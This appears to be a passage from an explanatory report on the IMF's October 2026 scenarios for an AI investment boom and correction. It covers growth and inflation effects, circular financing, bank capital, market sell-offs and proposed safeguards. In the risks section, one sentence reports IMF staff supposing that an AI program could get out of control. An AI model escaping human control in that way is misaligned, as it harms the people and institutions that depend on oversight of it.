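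World GDP is still 0.2% above the baseline by 2029, a third of the gain under strong returns. Asian suppliers can partly make up for missed sales by charging more, while the United States pays more for its imports.

US inflation is 0.4 percentage points higher by 2028, which takes a severe shortage. In the earlier example, computers, phones and similar devices made up 1.5% of household spending, so their prices would have to rise by about 27% to add 0.4 points directly. A smaller price rise could be enough if businesses also passed on the higher cost of their own equipment.

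The Federal Reserve responds by setting its policy rate about 0.7 percentage points above the baseline. Under the Taylor rule used earlier, a 0.4-point rise in expected inflation raises the recommended rate by 0.6 points (0.4 × 1.5), and slightly stronger demand could account for the rest of the increase.

Higher interest rates pass the cost of the shortage on to people who have nothing to do with AI, such as families taking out mortgages. According to 凤凰网, the bottlenecks slow growth in the short term, before the productivity gains arrive.

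### Market correction

In this scenario, the expected productivity gains don't arrive on time, or AI companies earn much less from them than investors had hoped. Investors lower their estimates of future profits, and US shares fall by 20%. Lenders also become more cautious, so companies find it harder and more expensive to borrow.

The fall in share prices reduces consumption through the wealth effect. In the earlier example, a 10% rise in share prices raised US consumption by roughly 0.7% of GDP. By the same arithmetic, a 20% fall would reduce consumption by about 1.4% of GDP, and output by somewhat less.

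AI investment falls too. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta cut their planned $740 billion of investment by a fifth, they would spend about $150 billion less, equal to 0.5% of US GDP. If imports make up 60% of that spending, US output would fall by 0.2%. Other companies would also invest less as credit tightened and their sales fell.

These rough figures are consistent with the IMF's result, a 1.8% loss of US GDP by 2028. They also suggest that most of that loss could come from consumers and ordinary businesses, not from data center construction.

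Asia's AI suppliers lose 1.7% of GDP in this scenario, mainly because their customers cancel orders. Their exports could fall a long way because they have grown so much. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网, and Japan's were up by a fifth. The dollar also weakens, which makes Asian goods more expensive for Americans but helps US exporters.

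Countries outside the AI industry would also lose output. The United States produces about 15% of world output at PPP. If "Asia's AI suppliers" includes China and Japan, those suppliers produce nearly 30%, and other countries would have to lose about 0.6% of GDP on average for the world loss to reach 1.1%. If it includes only smaller economies such as South Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia, the average loss elsewhere would have to be about 0.9%. Igan told Yicai that stress in stock markets could spread to government bonds and harm countries that had not yet benefited from AI.

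### What a 1.1% loss means for yearly growth

The 1.1% is a loss in the level of GDP by 2028, not a cut in growth every year. To convert it into growth, one has to know how much the gap between the scenario and the baseline widens each year:

growth in the scenario ≈ baseline growth − increase in the gap that year

Suppose the correction begins in 2027 and baseline growth is 3.4% in both 2027 and 2028. The 2027 figure is the IMF's forecast, and the 2028 figure is an assumption to keep the example simple.

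| When the 1.1% loss occurs | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Evenly over two years | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.4% in 2027 and the rest in 2028 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| All in 2027 | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| All in 2028 | 3.4% | 2.3% |

If the loss is spread evenly, the correction would cut growth by a little more than half a percentage point a year. The world economy would grow by 2.8% in 2027, less than in 2026 but well above the roughly 2% that the IMF considers close to a global recession. A sudden correction could bring a single year's growth close to 2%.

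Growth returns to normal in the fourth row of the table, but the lost output doesn't come back. At today's prices, 1.1% of world output is about $1.3 trillion a year. The economy would have to grow faster than the baseline for a while to catch up.

凤凰网 instead reports a fall of up to 1.3 percentage points in the *growth rate* in 2028. That doesn't match the other account, because such a fall would leave GDP about 1.3% below the baseline unless it had been above the baseline the year before. The larger number may be based on market exchange rates, which give more weight to the United States. Igan told Yicai that world activity could be 1.1% lower by 2028, so 1.1% is the safer figure.

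### Are the risks balanced?

The loss in the market correction is nearly twice the gain from strong returns, and it comes a year earlier. If these were the only two possibilities, the average outcome would be worse than the baseline once the probability of a correction exceeded about 35%. If all three scenarios were equally likely, the average would be about 0.1% below the baseline.

The comparison may understate AI's benefits, because the gains could last longer than the losses. Under strong returns, the benefit keeps growing after 2029, while an economy can recover from a fall in share prices. The scenarios can also follow one another. Investors could lose patience in 2027, and AI could still raise productivity in the 2030s. Georgieva said in Bangkok that some turbulence was hard to avoid even if AI's benefits eventually arrived.

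At least one outside forecaster expects something close to the correction. In November, Capital Economics, a British research firm, forecast that the S&P 500 index of large US companies would end 2027 about 17% below its early-October peak, according to Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*. The firm expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, reducing GDP. This is its central forecast, and the fall in stocks is not much smaller than the 20% in the IMF's bad scenario.

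### The commodity and bond market scenario

Box 1.2 also includes a scenario for trouble in commodity and bond markets, and a separate WEO table gives the economic outlook under that scenario. Neither Yicai nor 凤凰网 reported the results. The main text of the WEO warns of a longer war and higher government borrowing costs. It also warns, 后 reported, that investors might reprice many kinds of assets at once for reasons unrelated to the war or AI, and move their money out of emerging economies into safer places.

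The IMF's April energy scenarios are only a rough guide to how large such losses could be, because they measure a different shock against an older forecast.

| Scenario | Effect on world output or growth |
| --- | --- |
| AI market correction (October) | GDP 1.1% lower by 2028 |
| Adverse energy scenario (April) | Growth 0.6 points lower in 2026 |
| Severe energy scenario (April) | Growth about 1.1 points lower in 2026 and 1.2 points lower in 2027 |

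The severe energy scenario would leave world GDP about 2.3% lower after two years, twice the loss from the AI correction. In April's milder "adverse" scenario, IMF staff assumed an average oil price of $100 a barrel, only about $4 more than in their October baseline for 2026. The October baseline is much less pessimistic because the economy coped with expensive oil better than the April scenario implied. The AI scenarios may contain a similar overestimate.

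The severe energy scenario and an AI correction would hurt different countries most. In April, the IMF estimated that the energy scenario would affect emerging and developing economies almost twice as much as advanced ones. An AI correction would begin in the United States and hit its technology suppliers hardest.

An AI correction would lower inflation by reducing demand, so central banks could cut interest rates. They would have much less freedom to do so after a rise in oil prices and bond yields. In April's severe scenario, world inflation exceeded 6% by 2027.

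### What the model may miss

**Bank failures and hidden debts.** Models of this kind usually represent a financial crisis as a rise in borrowing costs. In a real crisis, some borrowers can't get a loan at any price, and one company's default can ruin its lenders. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in November that complex financing made it harder to judge who would suffer if an AI borrower failed, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). The same article reported that AI-linked borrowing would exceed $800 billion in 2026. The strongest reason to think the model is adequate is that the biggest builders have a lot of cash, as Atsi Sheth of the rating agency Moody's pointed out, but this doesn't apply to smaller data center companies that depend on loans.

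**Share prices could fall further than the IMF assumes.** The IMF's 20% fall isn't extreme, given that the S&P 500 lost nearly half its value between 2000 and 2002. In January, the IMF estimated that US shares were overvalued by about half as much as in that earlier boom. That makes a smaller fall plausible, but prices can also drop below a reasonable value. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach (2026) studied falls of 25%, 35% and 50%. They multiplied households' losses by how much people cut spending for each dollar they lose, and projected substantial declines in US consumption.

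The rating agency Fitch tested a 35% fall in US shares over six months, along with a 15% fall abroad and a sharp drop in AI investment. US GDP would shrink by 0.6% in 2027 and world growth could fall below 1%, according to 金融界's *惠誉评级压力情景显示AI市场崩盘或致美股半年跌35%* (2026), an AI-written summary of the report. The US figure is 2.9 points below the IMF's 2.3% forecast. Scaling up the IMF's 1.8% loss in proportion to the fall in shares gives 3.2%, so the two estimates for the United States are roughly similar, although Fitch's loss comes much faster.

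Fitch also assumed that the Federal Reserve would cut its policy rate by 3.25 percentage points. The rate was between 3.75% and 4% in late October, so the cut would bring it to between 0.5% and 0.75%, leaving little room for more cuts. If share prices fell even further, the Fed would have to rely on less familiar tools, such as buying bonds.

Kurtenbach reported that Vamvakidis listed an AI correction, rising bond yields and cyberthreats as separate risks, but they could easily occur together. IMF staff noted that an AI program could destroy confidence in AI if it got out of control or if someone used it for a devastating cyberattack. The attack would also damage banks or power grids just as investors were selling shares.

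The war could also make a correction worse. By the IMF's rule of thumb, a further 25% rise in energy prices would reduce world output by up to 0.5%. Added to the loss from the AI correction, that makes a total of up to 1.6%. The combined loss could be larger than this sum if central banks hesitated to cut rates while fuel prices were rising, or smaller if a weaker world economy used less oil and brought its price down.

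Taiwan isn't in the G20, so the G20 model would combine it with other economies. Taiwan depends so heavily on chips that it could have a very deep recession, and the average for such a large group might not show it.

The model might also overestimate some losses. If AI companies stopped building, electricians and power plants would become available to everyone else. Governments could also spend more to support their economies, though many have less room to do so than before the pandemic.

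### How the scenarios have changed since 2025

The IMF simulated an AI correction in October 2025 too. In that scenario, a "moderate" fall in the value of AI shares came with a general tightening of financial conditions. World growth was 0.4% lower in 2026 than in the baseline, according to the January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update*.

The IMF's optimistic estimates have fallen. The strong returns scenario adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to world growth until 2029, less than the 0.3 points that IMF staff had thought possible for 2026. Over a decade it adds only about 0.1 points a year, at the low end of their January range of 0.1 to 0.8 points. One reason could be that the boom has already raised the baseline, which leaves less room for growth to exceed it.

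The main change in the IMF's simulated correction is that it now keeps reducing growth beyond the first year. The estimated loss rose from 0.4% to 1.1%, but the older figure covers one year and the new one probably covers about two. Over two years, the new loss would average 0.55 points a year, not much more than the earlier 0.4.

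## How could a fall in AI investment spread, and what did policymakers say?

A fall in AI investment would first hit the companies that sell chips, servers and construction work. It could then hurt people with no connection to AI, because AI companies make up a large part of the stock market and borrow heavily. The IMF's October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* (GFSR), a study of risks to banks and markets published the same day as the WEO, examined these links. It listed an AI-driven market correction as one of three main risks, along with a sharp rise in government bond yields and cyberattacks.

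The IMF was less worried in April. Its *全球金融稳定报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of that month's Global Financial Stability Report, said that a long war could slow AI investment considerably but that the effect on financial stability seemed fairly limited. Even in October, the IMF thought the three risks would threaten the whole system only if other financial weaknesses amplified them, Xinhua reported.

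### Canceled orders

Tenreyro said in Bangkok that world trade grew by 8.3% between 2023 and 2025, but would have grown by closer to 4.6% without AI-related products, according to *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026), an AFP article in The Express Tribune. These products therefore accounted for about 45% of the growth, and exporters could lose much of it if orders for them fell.

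Some suppliers can lose sales even if buyers only stop increasing their orders. Suppose a chipmaker sells $100 billion of chips a year, expects sales to rise by 20%, and orders $20 billion of new machines to make the extra chips. If its sales stay at $100 billion instead, it doesn't need the new machines, and the machine makers lose $20 billion in sales. Economists call this the accelerator effect, and it would matter most to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make chipmaking equipment.

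IMF staff expect the United States to suffer most, followed by Asia, with Britain and the euro area suffering less, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026).

AFP also reported an IMF projection that a decline in AI investment could reduce world GDP by 0.4% by 2028, much less than the 1.1% loss in the WEO's market correction scenario. The smaller figure may cover only lower investment, while the larger one also includes falling share prices and tighter credit. If so, these financial effects would account for the other 0.7 points, which is most of the loss in that scenario.

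### Share prices and forced sales

Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla make up more than 35% of the value of the S&P 500, up from 12% ten years ago, 金融界 reported. If those seven shares fell by 30%, the index would fall by more than 10% even if no other share price changed. Many Americans who have never chosen to invest in AI would lose money, because their retirement savings are in funds that track the index.

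Foreign investors would lose money too. Athanasios Vamvakidis of the IMF said that the rest of the world's exposure to US assets, and to AI-related assets in particular, was at a record high. These investors also face currency risk. If US shares fall by 20%, as in the IMF's scenario, and the dollar loses 5% against the euro, a European investor in those shares loses 24% in euros.

Borrowed money can make a fall in share prices steeper. Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares with $50 of her own money and $50 borrowed from a broker, who requires her stake to remain at least 40% of the shares' value.

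| Fall in share price | Value of shares | Her own stake | Shares she must sell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $90 | $40 (44%) | $0 |
| 20% | $80 | $30 (38%) | $5 |
| 30% | $70 | $20 (29%) | $20 |

Forced sales start suddenly, grow quickly and push prices down further, which forces other borrowers to sell. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, reports that hedge funds' gross equity positions (the total size of their bets on shares) and investors' margin loans together equal about 15% of advanced economies' GDP. That overstates the borrowing, since funds pay for part of their positions with their own money, but the figure has grown since 2024.

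### Debt behind the data centers

The largest data center operators, often called hyperscalers, used to pay for most of their building from profits. They now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds (bonds that rating agencies consider relatively safe), up from less than 1% in 2024, Stan reported. Amazon alone sold about $54 billion of bonds in March 2026, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026).

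These companies need to borrow more because their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, is falling fast. By late October it had turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

Hyperscalers have large businesses besides AI whose income can repay their bonds. Neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out computing power for AI, have more debt and lower profits. Suppose a neocloud buys $100 of servers with $20 of its own money and $80 of loans, and its main customer then goes bankrupt. If the used servers sell for $50, the neocloud loses its $20 and its lenders lose $30. Lenders to a failed office developer face the same problem, but office buildings usually keep their value longer than computer chips.

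IMF staff were especially concerned about circular deals, in which an AI company invests in one of its customers. They examined 14 deals made since 2023. Investors, led by hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI firms, alongside $650 billion of debt, and in return received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. The firms that received the equity owe about $320 billion of the debt, and a handful of them account for most of the funding and promised revenue.

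A hypothetical example shows why these deals worry the IMF. A cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer and lends it another $10 billion. The developer promises to rent $30 billion of computing power.

| What the cloud company gets | If the developer succeeds | If the developer fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of its shares | $20 billion | $0 |
| Loan repaid | $10 billion | $4 billion |
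| Revenue from renting out computers | $30 billion | $5 billion |

The cloud company loses on all three at once, which IMF staff call "wrong-way risk". Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, called it a "triple whammy". An ordinary lender to the developer would lose only on the loan, but the cloud company would also have empty data centers to fill, possibly while other cloud companies were looking for new customers too.

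Circular deals can be sound. A supplier may know better than a bank whether an AI developer has a good product, and the developer needs computers before it can earn money. The promised revenue is real if people outside the circle end up paying for AI. But it isn't independent evidence of demand, since the seller provided part of the money.

### How AI losses could make other loans harder to get

Banks lend both to AI companies and to other investors in AI. Many of those investors are nonbanks, such as hedge funds, insurers and private credit funds, which collect money from investors and lend it to companies. Nonbanks hold about half of the world's financial assets, according to *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* (Adrian, 2025).

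US banks' loans to nonbanks grew by 18% in 2026, and their exposures to private equity and private credit by 30%, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), which cites the GFSR. IMF staff wrote that these exposures don't seem dangerous to the system on their own but "could become a meaningful source of losses under severe stress". The figures cover lending for all purposes, so they don't show how much AI debt the banks have taken on.

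Even a small loss can lead a bank to lend much less. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans and $8 of capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses, and regulators require capital of at least 8% of loans. If the bank loses $2, its remaining $6 of capital supports only $75 of loans. Unless it raises new capital, it has to cut its lending by far more than it lost, and it may turn away restaurants and farmers as well as data centers. Most banks hold more capital than regulators require, so they can absorb some losses without cutting loans.

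Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, reported that the world's banks remained resilient overall in the adverse scenario of the IMF's stress test. But banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% in the previous year's test. If those banks all tried to shrink at once, many of their borrowers would have trouble finding another lender.

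Private credit funds could cause a similar squeeze. Some have promised companies credit lines, which let them borrow on demand up to a set limit. In a crisis, many companies borrow the full amount to be safe, just when the fund's own investors may want their money back. The fund then has little left for new loans, and companies that urgently need credit lose access to it. Pension funds and insurers have also moved more money into assets that are hard to sell, and they often use the same asset managers, which makes them more likely to all sell at once.

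### The debate in Bangkok

Although Georgieva credited the AI boom with supporting the world economy, she warned AFP that countries everywhere would notice if the industry slowed down. She described a loss of confidence in which money "runs away from AI", putting financial stability at risk.

Central bankers were more enthusiastic about AI. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said that AI was visible in GDP, the stock market and the bond market, and that "it's just the beginning". Fed chairman Kevin Warsh called AI the "most consequential change" to the world economy in his lifetime and "a huge benefit". He also expected a "very bumpy" path, partly because nobody yet knows how the AI market will be organized, which affects how the benefit is split between AI companies and their customers.

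Economists at Moody's Analytics, a research firm, were more worried about the war. They warned that a long conflict could "puncture" the AI boom by raising electricity costs and interest rates, which would make investors doubt that AI companies could become profitable.

### Reasons to expect the boom to last

The best argument against calling the boom a bubble is that the core AI companies are profitable, whereas many of the internet companies whose shares collapsed in 2000 had never made a profit. IMF staff acknowledged that these AI companies were still making profits and that this eased concern about their share prices, according to Caixin's *IMF预警金融稳定三大风险* (2026). Vamvakidis and Wu called the earnings growth of the companies driving the boom exceptional.

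But some of those profits come from the building boom itself, so strong earnings are weaker evidence of lasting demand than they appear. Suppose a chipmaker sells $100 billion of processors that cost $30 billion to make. It reports a $70 billion profit at once. The buyer spreads the cost over five years, so it reports only a $20 billion expense in the first year. The two companies' combined profit rises by $50 billion before anyone has paid to use AI. If the buyer orders nothing the next year, the chipmaker's $70 billion profit disappears, and the buyer still reports a $20 billion expense.

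Revenue from AI's users is better evidence, and it is growing quickly. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. It still made an operating loss, and it has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can meet those commitments only if it continues to grow quickly or pays over a very long time.

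Forecasters have also been too pessimistic before. WTO economists wrongly expected AI trade to slow in 2026 and now expect AI-related investment to continue into 2027, 潘 reported. The financial system has some protection because most banks would remain adequately capitalized in the IMF's simulated AI correction, and hyperscalers only recently began to borrow on this scale.

IMF staff saw growing evidence that AI could succeed with less investment than the hyperscalers are making, 金融界 reported. That would help businesses that use AI but hurt the countries that supply data centers, at least at first.

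### What happened to AI shares after the meetings

Chip shares fell on the day the GFSR came out, after the head of the chip company Broadcom compared many AI investors to casino gamblers, and much larger falls followed.

The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and thought the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections might slow data center construction. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight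 Month...* (2026).

After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026), only 0.5% lower than a month before. The IMF's market correction is more severe, with US shares as a whole falling by 20%, but chip companies' shareholders have already lost more than that.

Spending on AI hardware was still rising quickly just before the November fall. Nvidia reported on 17 November that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Most of those sales took place before the fall, so they don't show how buyers responded to it.

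### Why companies can keep building while their shares fall

A share's price depends on profits many years ahead, so it can change a lot when this year's business doesn't. In a simple model, where a company pays out all its profit and that profit grows at a steady rate forever:

share price = next year's profit per share ÷ (return investors require − growth rate of profit)

If investors expect a profit of $5 a share next year, expect profit to grow by 4% a year and require an 8% return, the share is worth $125. If they lower their growth estimate to 3%, the share is worth $100. That is a 20% fall, even though next year's expected profit is the same and the company may not have changed its building plans. A one-percentage-point rise in the required return, for example because government bonds pay more, has the same effect.

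Companies also tend to finish projects they have started. Suppose a company has spent $60 on a data center that needs another $40, and it now expects to earn only $70 from the finished building. Finishing would leave it with a $30 loss, but stopping would lose the full $60, so it is better off finishing. Investment already under way can therefore continue for a year or more after investors lose confidence, while projects that haven't begun are easier to drop.

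Contracts make it even harder for companies to stop investing. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, plus some unrelated items.

The five companies' $3 trillion in commitments protects growth less than it appears to. If they paid it evenly over ten years, they would spend $300 billion a year, less than half of what four of them plan to invest in 2026. They could therefore meet every commitment and still cut their investment sharply. Lease payments on existing buildings also don't fund new construction. Even if investment held steady at its 2026 level, it would add nothing further to growth.

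Falling share prices can eventually reduce investment. Hyperscalers can pay for construction with cash and bonds, but smaller AI companies often need to sell new shares. If a company's share price halves, it has to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, and its existing owners may refuse to approve the sale. Lenders may also see the fall as a warning and charge higher interest. Data centers planned for 2027 and 2028 are therefore more exposed to the autumn's losses than those already under construction.

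### Proposed safeguards and the objections to them

Vamvakidis and Wu recommended limiting leverage in AI and private credit, partly by making banks hold more capital against loans to those sectors and capping how much they can lend to them. For example, regulators might raise the capital required against a $100 loan from $8 to $12. If capital costs the bank 12% a year and other funding costs 5%, the extra $4 would add about $0.28 a year to the cost of the loan. A hyperscaler would hardly notice that increase, but the bank could absorb a $12 loss instead of an $8 one.

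A more serious objection is that lending would move to funds with lighter supervision. The IMF's proposal partly addresses this by also limiting banks' loans to private credit funds, but pension funds and insurers could still lend to those funds. Stricter rules could also slow construction while it is supporting growth, though waiting until the boom ends would mean tightening them just as banks are taking losses.

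In April, IMF staff called on supervisors to close gaps in their data on nonbanks, share data across borders and test how nonbanks would cope in a crisis. Private loans rarely change hands, so private credit funds have to estimate their value, and two funds can value the same loan differently. Better data would help supervisors notice when many funds depend on the same few AI companies.

Publishing bad news could also cause the withdrawals that supervisors fear. IMF staff wrote in April that investors were already withdrawing money from private credit faster because they worried about borrowers. But investors who can't tell good funds from bad ones may withdraw from both. Funds that lend money for five years could reduce the danger by not promising to return it to investors within a month.

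IMF staff want financial firms to report cyber incidents better and test their defenses. In more than 70% of reported cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it, more than double the share in 2021. An attack on a large cloud provider could interrupt banks' payments and AI companies' revenue.

On 16 October, Georgieva said of AI, "If there are no safeguards, then the risks may exceed the opportunities." AFP interpreted this as linking regulation to future investment. President Trump has urged more limited regulation, while some people in the industry want laws to reduce the risks. Rules can delay products and raise costs, but they can also encourage investment if businesses hesitate to use AI because they don't know who would be responsible for any harm it caused.

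**Room in public budgets.** A government with low debt can borrow to support workers and companies after a crash. According to the Spanish bank Santander's summary of the GFSR, high debt and inflation have left governments and central banks less able to provide this support than they were for much of the past two decades. Vamvakidis and Wu want governments to put debt on a sustainable path, and developing countries to rebuild their reserves while they can still borrow on fairly good terms.

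Saving for the next crisis means spending less now. That is easier to justify in the United States, where AI investment is adding to demand, than in a poor country that has gained very little from the boom and would have to cut public services to prepare for its end.
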